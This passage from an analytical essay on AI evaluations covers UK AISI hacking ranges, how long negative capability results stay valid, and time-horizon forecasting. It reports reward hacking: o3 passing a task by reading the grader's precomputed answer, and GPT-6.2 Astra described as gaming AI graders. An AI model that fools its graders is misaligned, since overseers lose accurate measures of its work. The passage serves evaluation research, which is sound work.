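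The oldest models' failures on this range are less informative. UK AISI gave GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet at most 10 million tokens per run, while Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6 had up to 100 million. It found that models kept making progress on this range as their token budgets grew, up to the largest it tested, so the older two models' failure to finish doesn't show how they would have done with Mythos Preview's budget.

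Cooling Tower is a test that imitates an organization running industrial equipment. Mythos Preview failed it in April because it got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network. The test therefore hardly measured its ability with industrial controls, and UK AISI warned against concluding from the failure that the model was bad at attacking industrial systems.

The failure lasted about a month. UK AISI then received a newer version of Mythos Preview, from later in its development, that beat Cooling Tower in three of ten runs. A negative result can therefore go out of date even if the model's name stays the same. The newer version also finished The Last Ones in six of ten runs, up from three of ten, but with so few runs that difference could easily be chance. Three successes in ten are compatible with a true success rate from about 7% to 65%.

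These ranges were easier than most real targets because they had no active defenders, lacked common security tools, and imposed no penalty for setting off alarms. UK AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access, but said it could not tell whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones. That question stayed open until the institute built a harder range.

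### Zero Energy

The harder range, Zero Energy, represents a company doing sensitive commercial research. UK AISI built it with the security firm SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre helped review the design. It has separate corporate, management and research sections, with protections such as encrypted internal traffic and software that detects attacks on individual machines (Zorz, 2026, *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*). The agents had to gain administrative control of the research section. They started with a connection to the network but no login details, and received no instructions beyond the goal.

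In each earlier range, the designers had planted a weak path for an agent to find. Zero Energy had no planted path, so UK AISI could not be sure in advance that any attack would work. This made it a better test of whether a model could find unplanned weaknesses, but a failure might show only that the network was secure.

UK AISI published the results on December 1, 2026, in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*. Both Astra models succeeded in every run they completed. An infrastructure problem unrelated to the test stopped GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol, an older OpenAI model that UK AISI ran for comparison, failed every time.

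The arithmetic that gives an upper bound on the success rate when every run fails also gives a lower bound when every run succeeds. Twelve successes in twelve runs imply, with 95% confidence, that GPT-6.2 Astra's success rate in this setup is at least 78%. The lower bound for GPT-6 Astra is 76%. If GPT-5.6 Sol also had 12 runs, its success rate could still be as high as 22%, but chance could not explain the gap between the models.

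GPT-5.6 Sol failed even though it was already near the top of other tests, having solved 96% of SWE-bench Verified. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, compares the two models on tests of individual skills. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 94% on simulated network attacks and 85% on finding and exploiting software flaws, while GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on both. Those tests left little room for improvement, but on Zero Energy the success rate rose from 0% with GPT-5.6 Sol to 100% with GPT-6 Astra.

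Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* that the range took UK AISI five months to design, build and secure. Henry de Zoete, the institute's chief executive, said his team had expected it to stay difficult for "a lot longer", but models beat it the first time the institute tried. The range can no longer separate the two Astra models by success rate, though it can still separate them by speed and cost. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, while GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours and cost $429.

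### The conditions of the test

Several conditions made Zero Energy easier to attack than a comparable real network, which limits what the result implies about attacks on real companies. As far as the published accounts show, all three OpenAI models were tested on the same range, so these conditions do little to weaken the finding that the Astra models are much better at this than GPT-5.6 Sol.

UK AISI switched off the safeguards that normally stop the models from helping with attacks, so the results show what the models can do, not what the public could get them to do. This is the right choice for a test of dangerous abilities because safeguards can fail. By late 2025 the institute had found a way around the safeguards of every system it had tested, although one took an expert more than seven hours. People can also remove safeguards from models with public weights. In 2026, UK AISI found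 that the best public-weight models performed about as well at hacking as closed models released four to seven months earlier. If that lag persists, anyone might be able to download a model with GPT-6.2 Astra's abilities by the middle of 2027.

The lack of defenders is a more serious limitation. Zero Energy had automatic protection on its machines, but no security team watched for intruders and no person or AI responded to alerts. A median attack of 15 or 43 hours would give a real team a long time to notice something. The models may also be no better than before at avoiding detection. GPT-6 Astra scored 52% on Irregular's evasion tests, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 51%. Success on Zero Energy is therefore weak evidence that an attack would succeed against a company whose staff responded during it.

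The models also had more access at the start than UK AISI intended. A misconfigured router let them reach protected internal systems without first breaking into the outer machines, so the test does not show whether they could have broken into those machines. One of Windows' built-in protections was also off because it worked badly in the simulation, and the systems had no security updates from September 2026 or later.

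The network's small size could make the test either easier or harder than a real attack. A large company has more for an attacker to search through, but its employees and outdated machines may also provide openings. Zero Energy had no real users, cloud services or old, forgotten systems.

In other respects, the test may have underestimated the models' abilities. UK AISI noted that a better scaffold, a larger budget or human guidance could improve the results. It also did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker.

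Even with these limits, it would be hard to make an inability argument for either Astra model. UK AISI said the results supported OpenAI's assessment that both had reached "Critical", a threshold for hacking ability in the company's safety policy. A case for releasing such a model has to depend on its safeguards instead. The remaining negative results concern harder targets. Irregular found that GPT-6 Astra could consistently find and exploit serious flaws in a range of systems but did not succeed against fully hardened ones.

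## How quickly a negative result expires

GPT-5.6 Sol failed every run on the Zero Energy range, and two later OpenAI models succeeded in every run they completed. Either a sudden leap in ability or steady improvement could produce this change. A measured rate of progress, combined with how success rates change as ability improves, gives a rough estimate of how long a negative result will stay valid.

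### How steady progress produces sudden success

An agent that gets each step of a task right with probability $r$ completes an $n$-step task with probability $r^n$, if the steps are independent and one mistake ruins the task. The table shows this probability for a 50-step task as the agent's error rate repeatedly halves.

| Errors per 100 steps | Success rate on a 50-step task | Chance that 12 runs all fail |
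|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.5% | 94% |
| 5 | 8% | 38% |
| 2.5 | 28% | 2% |
| 1.25 | 53% | 0.01% |

The agent improves by the same proportion from each row to the next. But an evaluator who makes 12 runs will almost certainly see only failures in the first row and at least one success in the third. If the evaluator skips the model in the second row, the ability will seem to have appeared suddenly.

Some of METR's tasks show jumps of this kind. METR compared Claude Opus 4.5 with Claude Opus 4.6, which came out two and a half months later, on the six public tasks that Opus 4.5 did not always complete. On one, a reinforcement-learning problem, Opus 4.5 failed every run and Opus 4.6 passed them all. The success rate rose from 0% to 83% on a task about finding the formula behind a set of data. It rose from 25% or 50% to at least 86% on three others, and stayed at 0% on the last. METR typically makes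 about eight attempts per task, so these rates are rough.

Real agents don't follow the simple model exactly. They can notice and correct mistakes, and Kwa and colleagues attribute the growth in time horizons mainly to greater reliability and a better ability to adapt to mistakes. Steps can also get harder when they are part of a longer task. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) tested this in four experiments with two open models, on a task where a program could check each step. Asking for twice as many steps lowered the models' average accuracy on the first steps, which were the same in both versions. The longer lists in the prompt seemed to cause the largest part of the drop. An agent's reliability on short tasks may therefore overstate how well it will do on long ones.

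### The expiry formula

For most tasks, nobody knows the number of steps or the chance of getting each one right. Time horizons offer a way around this. In METR's curve, the odds of success are $(h/t)^{\beta}$, where $h$ is the agent's 50% horizon, $t$ is the time the task takes a person and $\beta$ is the steepness of the curve. The logarithm of the odds, called the logit, is

$$\operatorname{logit} p = \ln\frac{p}{1-p} = \beta\,(\ln h - \ln t)$$

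The task stays the same, so $t$ is constant. Each time the horizon doubles, the logit rises by $s = \beta \ln 2$. If the best available horizon doubles every $D$ months, the time for the success rate to rise from $p_0$ to $p_1$ is

$$T = D \times \frac{\operatorname{logit} p_1 - \operatorname{logit} p_0}{s}$$

GPT-5's published time horizons are 137 minutes at 50% success and 25 minutes at 80%, which gives $\beta \approx 0.815$ and $s \approx 0.56$. Each doubling of the horizon therefore multiplies the odds of success by about 1.76. Raising the success rate from 5% to 50% moves the logit from −2.94 to 0, which takes about 5.2 doublings. That is about 36 months if the horizon doubles every seven months, and 19 months if it doubles every 3.6. METR has published both doubling times, as well as one of 131 days.

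| Rise in success rate | Doublings needed | Months, doubling every 7 months | Months, doubling every 131 days | Months, doubling every 3.6 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% to 10% | 4.2 | 30 | 18 | 15 |
| 5% to 20% | 2.8 | 19 | 12 | 10 |
| 5% to 50% | 5.2 | 36 | 22 | 19 |
| 20% to 80% | 4.9 | 34 | 21 | 18 |

Readers can't work out $p_0$ from a score of zero. After 48 failures in 48 runs, the success rate could be as high as 6%, and would then reach 50% in about 18 months at the fastest of these rates. It could also be 0.1%, and would then take 44 months to reach 50%. From a negative result alone, readers can therefore estimate roughly how soon it might expire, but not how long it might last.

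The calculation is easier if someone has measured how long the task takes a person. An agent reaches a 50% success rate when its horizon equals the length of the task. For eight-hour tasks, GPT-5's horizon would have to grow from 137 minutes to 480, or 1.8 doublings. That would take about 13 months at the slow rate and six and a half months at the fast one.

### What the formula assumes

The formula uses the slope of one model's curve to predict the success of later models, so it works only if their slopes are similar. There is some evidence that they are. When METR compared ways of fitting its data, a single slope for all models gave the best predictions for groups of tasks left out of the fit. Fithian also tested a shared slope, which beat METR's usual method on 11 of 12 measures of accuracy.

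The slope is less clear. METR's standard fit gave Opus 4.6 a 50% horizon of 12 hours and an 80% horizon of a little over one hour. When METR experimentally changed every failure on tasks shorter than 15 minutes to a success, the 50% horizon fell to nine hours and the 80% horizon rose to just over two, because occasional failures on easy tasks no longer flattened the curve. At a 3.6-month doubling time, going from 5% to 50% success takes roughly 26 months with the first pair of horizons and about 17 months with the second.

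The low end of the curve is also uncertain. For GPT-5, a 5% success rate corresponds to tasks 37 times as long as its horizon, or about 85 hours of human work. METR has no tasks longer than 30 hours, so this part of the curve is an extrapolation.

A different curve would give a much shorter expiry time. In 2025 Toby Ord suggested that an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of a task, measured in human working time. Its success rate would then halve each time the task grew by one horizon, and going from 5% to 50% would take 2.1 doublings, or about eight months at the fast rate instead of 19.

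Ord later withdrew the suggestion. Success falls more slowly with task length than a constant failure rate implies, and Ord concluded that agents become less likely to fail as a task goes on. Zhao shows that this conclusion doesn't follow from the data. If each task has its own constant failure rate, and some tasks have much higher rates than others, averaging across tasks can produce exactly METR's curve. This works for any $\beta$ of 1 or less, including GPT-5's.

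Tasks do seem to differ a great deal. Zhao cites Fithian's finding that, in 83% of cases, METR's repeated runs of one agent on one task all had the same result, compared with about 60% if the runs had been independent. A rise in the success rate from 5% to 50% on a set of tasks may therefore consist mostly of individual tasks going from never solved to always solved at different times. The formula estimates how fast the average rises, so failure on any particular task may end much earlier or later than the formula suggests, and more suddenly.

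The formula also treats progress as smooth, but models come out one at a time, so a negative result may hold for months and then expire on the day a new model is released. If the doubling time keeps shrinking, the formula gives dates that are too late. For example, if the first doubling took 3.6 months and each later one took 10% less time than the one before, the rise from 5% to 50% would take 15 months instead of 19.

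### Two checks

UK AISI's software tests provide a check using data that METR did not collect. On tasks that take a person an hour or more, the best model's success rate rose from less than 5% in late 2023 to more than 40% in mid-2025, about 20 months later. By the formula, a rise from 5% to 40% takes 4.5 doublings. That would take 19 months at METR's 131-day doubling time for models since 2023, which is very close to the actual time, and 31 months at seven months per doubling.

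The match is partly luck. The two scores are only limits, so the real rise was larger than 5% to 40%, and the dates are approximate. The slope also comes from GPT-5, which was released at the end of the period. Still, the check suggests that the formula gives roughly the right answer for a broad set of tasks when the doubling time is correct.

The formula does badly on the five RE-Bench problems in METR's January 2026 set of tasks. METR's pass rates on these problems average 40% for Opus 4.5 and 97% for Opus 4.6. By the formula, that rise should take 6.9 doublings, or about 25 months at the fast rate, but it took two and a half months. With only five similar problems, an improvement in one kind of work can change nearly all the results at once. Many tests of dangerous abilities are just as small and specialized, so their negative results could expire much faster than the formula suggests.

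### How the measured rates changed

The doubling time affects the result in direct proportion, and both METR and UK AISI have had to shorten theirs.

| Estimate | Tasks and period | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| METR, March 2025 | software and research, since 2019 | about 7 months |
| METR, January 2026 | older set of tasks, since 2023 | 165 days |
| METR, January 2026 | newer set of tasks, since 2023 | 131 days |
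| METR, January 2026 | newer set of tasks, since 2024 | 89 days |
| METR, November 2026 | mostly software | 3.6 months |
| UK AISI, November 2025 | hacking | 8 months |
| UK AISI, February 2026 | hacking, since late 2024 | 4.7 months |

The drop from seven months to 131 days has two causes of about equal size. For the whole period since 2019, METR still gets a doubling time of 196 days, which it rounds to seven months. Starting the trend in 2023 shortens that to 165 days on the old tasks, which is evidence that progress sped up. The other 34 days come from the change of tasks and may not reflect any change in the models. The 95% range for the 131-day figure is 107 to 161 days, so by the formula a rise from 5% to 50% would take between 18 and 28 months.

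In METR's November 2026 update, Kinniment and colleagues found a doubling time of about 3.6 months (110 days). This is longer than the 89 days METR had reported for the period since 2024, but the update used new, harder tasks, so the difference doesn't show that progress slowed.

UK AISI's estimate of the doubling time for hacking changed even faster, from eight months in November 2025 to 4.7 months by February 2026. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then both did substantially better than either trend predicted. UK AISI says it is unclear whether the two models are exceptions or the start of a faster trend. They completed nearly all of its longest tasks, so the institute cannot tell how far above the trend they are.

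UK AISI's trend is based on few models, but leaving out any one of them moves the estimated doubling time only from 4.7 months to between 4.1 and 5.0 months. UK AISI also calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months from METR's software results since late 2024, using the 80% horizon. Different teams with different tasks therefore found similar rates, although software and hacking are related skills.

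Claude Sonnet 4.5 had an 80% horizon of 16 minutes under the institute's limit of 2.5 million tokens per attempt. Horizons measured under this limit understate what models can do, so estimates based on them of when models will stop failing a hacking test will tend to be too late. The limit probably also makes progress look slower than it is, because newer models gain more from extra tokens.

The rate still seems to be changing. METR had unusual access to Anthropic for an assessment in October 2026. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's estimate that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR also concluded that AI's own contribution to research probably caused most of the speedup. Outsiders cannot check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence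 that METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

### Objections to time horizons

Most critics of METR's trend accept that models are improving. Their objections are about what the horizons measure and how precise they are.

The human times are uncertain. METR estimates that 80% of individual people's times fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length. Where nobody completed a task, researchers guessed its length, and 80% of those guesses fall within a factor of four. The times for the longest tasks are probably too high, since extreme values in noisy data tend to be exaggerated. Correcting for this might lower the best models' 50% horizons by about 30%, though METR cannot rule out any reduction from 0% to 60%.

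Such errors affect the doubling time much less. If every human time were twice as long as it should be, every horizon would be too, and the growth rate would stay the same. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalyzed the data with the uncertainty in human times included. The horizons could shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. If METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, the times for those tasks would be too short compared with the times for easy tasks, which could change the doubling time. This possible bias remains untested.

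Fithian found that 30-minute tasks are hardly more difficult for AI than two-minute ones, so a doubling of the time horizon within that range may reflect little improvement in capability. The best models crossed the range between 2023 and early 2025, and the ease of crossing it may explain part of the acceleration measured in that period. Fithian does not dispute that horizons have grown exponentially. Above 30 minutes, difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time, as METR's method assumes, so the formula should work better for long tasks. Below 30 minutes, it will tend to give dates that are too late, because a model that starts passing two-minute tasks will soon pass half-hour ones.

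Critics also point to the small number of long tasks. *How to game the METR plot* counts only 14 in the range that mattered for models at the time. Most were hacking and machine-learning problems, which developers train their models to solve, and one or two extra successes would noticeably raise a model's horizon. METR has since added more long tasks. It also checked whether models do better on the tasks it has published, which could have ended up in their training data. Removing those tasks changed the 50% horizon by no more than about 10% for most models, but cut it by 40% for Opus 4.6, from 12 hours to about seven. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR suspects that Opus 4.6 is just very good at optimization problems. The comparison cannot measure how much models gain from training on similar tasks.

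That kind of training makes horizons a worse guide to AI in general, but not necessarily to when a negative result will expire. Failures at a skill will end sooner if developers train for it, and may last longer than METR's trend implies if nobody does. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) found similar exponential growth in domains beyond software and research, though from very different levels.

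Transformer's *Against the METR graph* argues that METR's tasks are too tidy. METR agrees that its tasks are cleaner than most jobs, and in its original study no model succeeded on more than 30% of the messiest half of the tasks, which are the most like real work. But with GPT-5's slope and a 3.6-month doubling time, a score of 30% could rise to 50% in a little over five months. The objection would be stronger if scores on messy tasks were also rising more slowly than scores on tidier ones.

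The most recent time horizon estimates are the least certain. After METR estimated Opus 4.6's horizon at between 5 and 66 hours, METR's David Rein wrote, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." The newsletter Understanding AI quotes him and concludes that the apparent acceleration in early 2026 might be a statistical artifact. The post *General capability and capabilities generally* makes a similar point about 2024, when time horizons and a broad index of benchmark scores both began rising faster. Because people design benchmarks with current models in mind, the two measures could share a bias. UK AISI's hour-long software tasks are some evidence against this, since scores rose sharply while the tasks' subject and difficulty stayed the same.

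### Forecasts

In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra forecast that the record time horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, but such a forecast depends heavily on the assumed doubling time. Starting from Opus 4.5's five-hour horizon at its release, the record would reach about 18 hours by the end of 2026 if it doubled every seven months, and about 61 hours if it doubled every 3.6 months. Cotra started from the slower trend, allowed for some speedup, and gave an 80% chance that the record would be less than about 40 hours.

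In March, after Opus 4.6, Cotra guessed that the record would be over 100 hours by the end of the year. The estimate of 12 hours for Opus 4.6 was imprecise, but the model had solved 14 of 19 tasks longer than eight hours at least some of the time. Cotra thought it implausible that agents would still fail half of all 24-hour tasks after ten more months of progress.

In November, Kinniment and colleagues reported horizons of up to 27 hours for public models. This is above Cotra's January median, with some weeks of the year left, but far below the March figure. Neither forecast can be scored exactly, because the 27 hours come from the new set of harder tasks. A rise from 12 hours in February to 27 in November would be little more than one doubling in nine months. That doesn't fit a doubling time of 3.6 months, so the 12-hour and 27-hour figures are probably not on the same scale.

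Another forecast from early 2026, in *METR Time Horizons*, was that growth in time horizons would return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027. Horizons were then growing about tenfold per year, up from about threefold before 2024. The reasoning was that developers had been rapidly increasing the share of computing power they spent on reinforcement learning, which could not continue for long. In November, METR measured a doubling every 3.6 months, which is still tenfold growth per year. If a slowdown has begun, it isn't visible in that estimate.

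Some forecasts from 2025 predicted faster progress than occurred. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, ryan_greenblatt (2025) describes having seen reasonable arguments for a 50% horizon of eight hours by that August, but GPT-5's was a little over two hours. In *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of very rapid progress, the best score on SWE-bench Verified reaches 85% by the end of the same month. A commenter on tdo's post pointed out that the actual best score was about 75%. But by September 2026 it was 97%, so anyone who concluded from the miss that 85% was far away would soon have been wrong.

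Very long tasks may need a different kind of forecast. Cotra points out that an hour of debugging is hard to split among several people, while a project that takes months usually consists of smaller pieces. An agent that can reliably do 80-hour pieces might therefore make progress on projects of almost any size, with other agents dividing up the work. Cotra doubts that this will fully work, because someone has to understand the whole project. To the extent that it does, agents could start succeeding at tasks of one month, six months and two years at about the same time. In that case, the formula would give dates that are much too late for the longest tasks.

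### When the tests run out

These calculations need tests that the best models still sometimes fail. Once models pass nearly everything, a test can't be used to tell them apart or to measure how fast they are improving. METR's *February 2026 progress report* described its enlarged set of tasks as nearly saturated a month after the tasks were released. By May, METR was warning that it could not reliably use them to measure horizons above 16 hours. A 2026 survey by Akhtar and colleagues found signs of saturation in nearly half of 60 widely used benchmarks.

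Replacing a saturated test gets more expensive as models improve. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that having two people attempt each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours and could easily cost more than a million dollars, excluding the cost of designing the tasks.

Researchers have therefore tried to get more information out of old tests. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (October 2026) starts from problems that the three strongest models of one half-year all solved. An AI judge compared pairs of correct solutions to these problems, written by those models and by models from the next half-year. The researchers used the comparisons to predict how well the newer models would do on harder problems. For 16 models from late 2025 and early 2026, the average squared error was 0.26, compared with 1.37 when assuming that each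 new model was only as good as the average older one. The method did especially well in coding and hacking.

The prediction method failed on the first reasoning models. Predictions of mathematical ability in early 2025, based on models from late 2024, had an average squared error of 0.24 for three models of the older type and 6.20 for five reasoning models, and they were too low for all five. Hiding the reasoning from the judge roughly halved the error, though that difference could be chance. The main problem was more likely that the new training method had changed how a model's written solutions relate to its ability. The size of the improvement is a less likely explanation, because in the later tests the error did not grow as new models pulled further ahead of the old ones.

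The expiry formula has the same weakness, since it assumes that the next models will improve as the last ones did. In March 2025, METR published a doubling time of seven months. At that rate, a rise from 5% to 50% starting then would take until spring 2028. With the 131-day doubling time that METR later measured for the period since 2023, it would take until early 2027.

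## Misleading gains and failures that have lasted

The expiry formula assumes that a higher score on an old test reflects a more capable model. But a score can also rise because answers have leaked into the training data or because the agent has fooled the grader. A negative result will then seem to have expired even though the model would still fail a new task of the same kind. Some abilities have also improved much more slowly than METR's 3.6-month doubling time suggests, and a few have declined.

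### Contamination

Developers train models largely on text from the internet, which includes many published tests. If a test's tasks or answers are in the training data, a model may recall an answer instead of working it out. This especially affects reruns, because the older model may have finished training before the test came out, while the newer one trained on text from after people had spent years posting the tasks, solutions and recorded attempts online. The newer model can then score higher even if the two are equally capable.

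SWE-bench takes its problems from popular open-source programs, whose developers had published the real fixes before the benchmark existed. In *The SWE-Bench Illusion* (2025), Liang, Garg and Moghaddam gave models only the text of a bug report and asked which file contained the bug. A model that had never seen the program should find this hard. The best result was 76% on SWE-bench Verified, compared with 53% on problems from programs outside SWE-bench.

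The 23-point difference suggests that models have memorized something about these programs, but it doesn't show how much contamination adds to their SWE-bench scores, because finding the right file is only the first step in a repair. Training may also have taught models more about famous programs than obscure ones, which would help with real work on the famous ones too. Contamination cannot explain every recent gain, since the Astra models beat UK AISI's Zero Energy range before any solution to it could have leaked.

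The usual protection is to keep tasks private. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026), which tests how well models design experiments, released none of its tasks for this reason. Private tasks can still leak, because an evaluator has to send them to whichever company runs the model. When METR tests a model with public weights, it uses only hosting companies that can process its private tasks without storing them. Secrecy also prevents outsiders from looking for faulty tasks. SWE-Bench Pro could be repaired only because reviewers could read its problems.

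### Reward hacking

Training that rewards high scores also rewards tricks that fool the grader, and a more capable model may be better at finding them. In a rerun, the newer model might therefore pass a task that the older one failed, even if it is no better at the skill the task was meant to test.

In *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), METR found that OpenAI's o3 cheated in about 30% of its runs on RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning engineering problems, but in less than 1% of runs on a larger set of mostly software tasks. One difference is that agents can see the scoring code in RE-Bench. In one run, o3 had to write a faster program, and it wrote one that looked up the correct answer the grader had already computed.

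METR searches by hand, with keywords and with language models to find runs that its reviewers should rescore. If nobody notices that a model cheated, the run still counts as a success. Rescoring can also understate a model's ability, because a model that cheated might have been able to do the task honestly.

An evaluator can at least put bounds on how much cheating inflates a gain. Suppose an old model passes 2 of 20 tasks and a new one passes 10, but reviewers find that the new model cheated on 4 of those 10. The new model can do at least 6 tasks honestly and perhaps all 10, so the real gain is between 4 and 8 tasks. Closing the loopholes and rerunning those 4 tasks would narrow the range.

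Language models may have trouble reviewing the newest models. *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes GPT-6.2 Astra as very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly, whether or not the user wanted it. This is a commentator's impression rather than a measurement, but it is a reason to have people check a sample of the runs that an AI grader passed.

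### Training towards known tasks

A developer that knows what a test covers can raise a model's score without having the answers. *How to game the METR plot* points out that METR has published a description of every task in HCAST, the collection that supplies most of its tasks between one minute and 16 hours. A developer could generate similar exercises for training or buy them from a data company. The post doesn't accuse anyone of doing this to improve a METR score, since developers have commercial reasons to train models in programming anyway.

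The post's main example is Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which solved about 60% of METR's tasks that take people one to two hours and none of those that take two to four. METR had only six tasks in the longer range, and most were hacking contests. The post's author suspects that Anthropic had avoided training the model to hack. If so, the model failed more because of the tasks' subject than their length, and a later model trained to hack could have passed them all at once. Its time horizon would have jumped even if it had become no better at other three-hour tasks.

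A commenter on the post compared three models' overall accuracy on METR's tasks to show how much a few extra successes matter. Accuracy was 66% for o3, 70% for GPT-5 and 75% for Claude Opus 4.5, but Opus 4.5's time horizon is about three times o3's.

Training that targets a skill gives a model real ability, unlike contamination or cheating. A model that has practiced on hacking contests can hack, so an earlier negative result about hacking no longer holds. But skills that weren't targeted may not have improved as much. In Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, the three measures that showed faster progress were concentrated in programming and mathematics, which developers had explicitly targeted. Epoch AI found no speedup on WeirdML V2, which tests models without external tools, a setup that recent training had not focused on. It cautions that it had only about a year of data on that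 benchmark from before reasoning models, so it could easily have missed a change.

Comparing scores on public and private tasks, as METR did with Opus 4.6, does not detect this effect if both sets of tasks cover the same subjects. To detect it, evaluators have to test other kinds of work, preferably kinds that developers have little reason to train for.

### Automatic and human scoring

Automatic checks can test whether code runs and gives the right output, but they usually can't measure whether anyone would want to use it. Maintainers of real projects also care whether code is readable, has tests and documentation, and fits the rest of the program. An agent trained to pass automatic checks gets no reward for these qualities.

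METR's *Algorithmic vs. Holistic Evaluation* (August 2025) compared algorithmic and holistic scoring of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's work on 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. The agent's code passed the projects' own tests 38% of the time, but none of the passing solutions was good enough to add to the project without changes. Common problems were missing tests, poor formatting and generally weak code. Much of the work was still useful, because the core functionality often worked and a person could have fixed the rest.

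This result affects the level of a score more than its trend. If human reviewers accept half of the solutions that pass automatic checks, and that share stays the same, usable work will grow as fast as the automatic score. If training improves only what the checks measure, the share will fall and the automatic score will rise faster than usable work. Evaluators can test whether the share has changed by having people review samples from the old and new models without knowing which model produced each one. Human review takes far more time than running automatic checks, so most reruns report only the automatic score.

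Automatic scoring can also be too strict, as it was on CORE-Bench, so human review is not just a way to lower scores.

### Tests on real work

Even the best models of late 2026 have fallen short when tested on companies' own work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's daily business. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees, although two of the six lead its index of AI capabilities, which combines many benchmarks.

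OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes a similar gap inside the company. According to Newsroom America's summary, OpenAI's models do worse on tasks from employees than on the easier-to-check tasks in METR's original suite.

Naam (2026) tried to measure the gap in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, using internal data that OpenAI and Google had published. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the 80% time horizon on real work was about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Horizons extrapolated from METR's results were 33 and 41 times as long, or roughly nine hours and six hours. Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than the extrapolations predicted.

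The comparison probably overstates the gap. Naam estimated the longer horizons from each model's score on Epoch AI's index rather than measuring them. The human times may not be comparable either, because METR's come from people new to the material. If the internal figures use the working time of experienced employees, and newcomers are 5 to 18 times slower, as they were on METR's own code, a 16-minute task at OpenAI might take a newcomer between 80 minutes and nearly five hours. That would account for much of the 33-fold difference.

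Real requests can also be impossible to complete, an objection that Naam discusses. If one request in five were impossible, an agent could never succeed more than 80% of the time, however short the tasks. Its 80% horizon would stay close to zero even if it completed every other request.

None of this explains why the internal horizon should grow more slowly, and the growth rate matters more for how long a negative result lasts. But Naam's evidence on growth covers only four months at one company, and the mix of tasks may have changed over that time, because employees tend to give harder work to better models.

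### Judging research

METR's November 2026 report includes a group of tasks that require judgment. In one, models designed evaluations that METR's staff found useless. In another, models rated philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

The evaluation-design results had nevertheless improved. According to Newsroom America, Kinniment and colleagues describe newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 as "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. The bar must be lower than what METR's staff would use, since they found none of the designs useful. An all-or-nothing count would not have shown this progress.

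METR has little evidence on judgment. Faisal notes that the new suite has few tasks that require it, which makes it hard to predict how quickly models will improve on such tasks. METR's Matt Putz told MIT Technology Review that this kind of work is much harder to study, and especially to quantify.

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) introduces a test that gives a numerical score. A model sees two AI safety research proposals, both generated by Claude Opus 4.6, and picks the better one. Experienced researchers scored each proposal from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements and revised their scores. The test includes only the 92 pairs on which the researchers were strongly confident.

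Random guessing would agree with the researchers on 50% of the pairs. Another human researcher would agree on an estimated 77%, which is a more realistic target than 100%. The best model, Claude Fable 5, reached 60% in August 2026, or 10 of the 27 points between guessing and human performance. This result is less impressive because the pairs were ones on which experts were confident, which should make them easier.

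Fable 5 scored 60% on only 92 pairs, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 50% to 69%. It was probably worse than human researchers, but it may have been hardly better than chance. Sarah Wang reran the test in November 2026 for *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE...* and found that two newer models scored close to chance and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it. A model that guesses will often score a little under 50%, and only a score below about 40% would be clear evidence that it prefers the proposals experts reject. Still, none of the three newer models showed any sign of improvement.

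TasteVal tests a related skill and reports very different results. A model acts as a researcher with a fixed problem and limited computing power. It designs an experiment, a separate coding agent runs it, and the model studies the result before designing the next one. Every model uses the same coding agent, so better programming skills give no advantage.

Sherburn recruited 24 human experts for the eight TasteVal problems and used the best human attempt at each problem as the standard. Opus 5.5 beat that standard by a factor of 2.3 (95% range 1.15 to 4.37), meaning it needed a bit less than half as much computing power to reach the experts' score. Its runs cost about a thirtieth as much as the experts' attempts.

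The difference may be partly because TasteVal lets models try an idea, see that it fails and choose another, while in TASTE they must judge before anyone has run an experiment. TasteVal also scores models on how the research turned out, whereas TASTE scores them on agreement with people who could be wrong. TASTE therefore doesn't support a conclusion as broad as "AI lacks research judgment."

The rate of progress on TasteVal depends heavily on the measure. Measured by computing power saved, the best models' advantage has doubled about every 3.0 months since December 2025, after doubling every 14 months before that. Measured by final score, performance has doubled every 14.6 months, with no sign of a speedup. Late in a research project, a lot of extra computing power may bring only a small improvement, so a slightly better score can correspond to a large saving in computing power. Someone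 using TasteVal to estimate when a failure will end could get answers that differ almost fivefold from the same runs.

### Tasks without written reasoning

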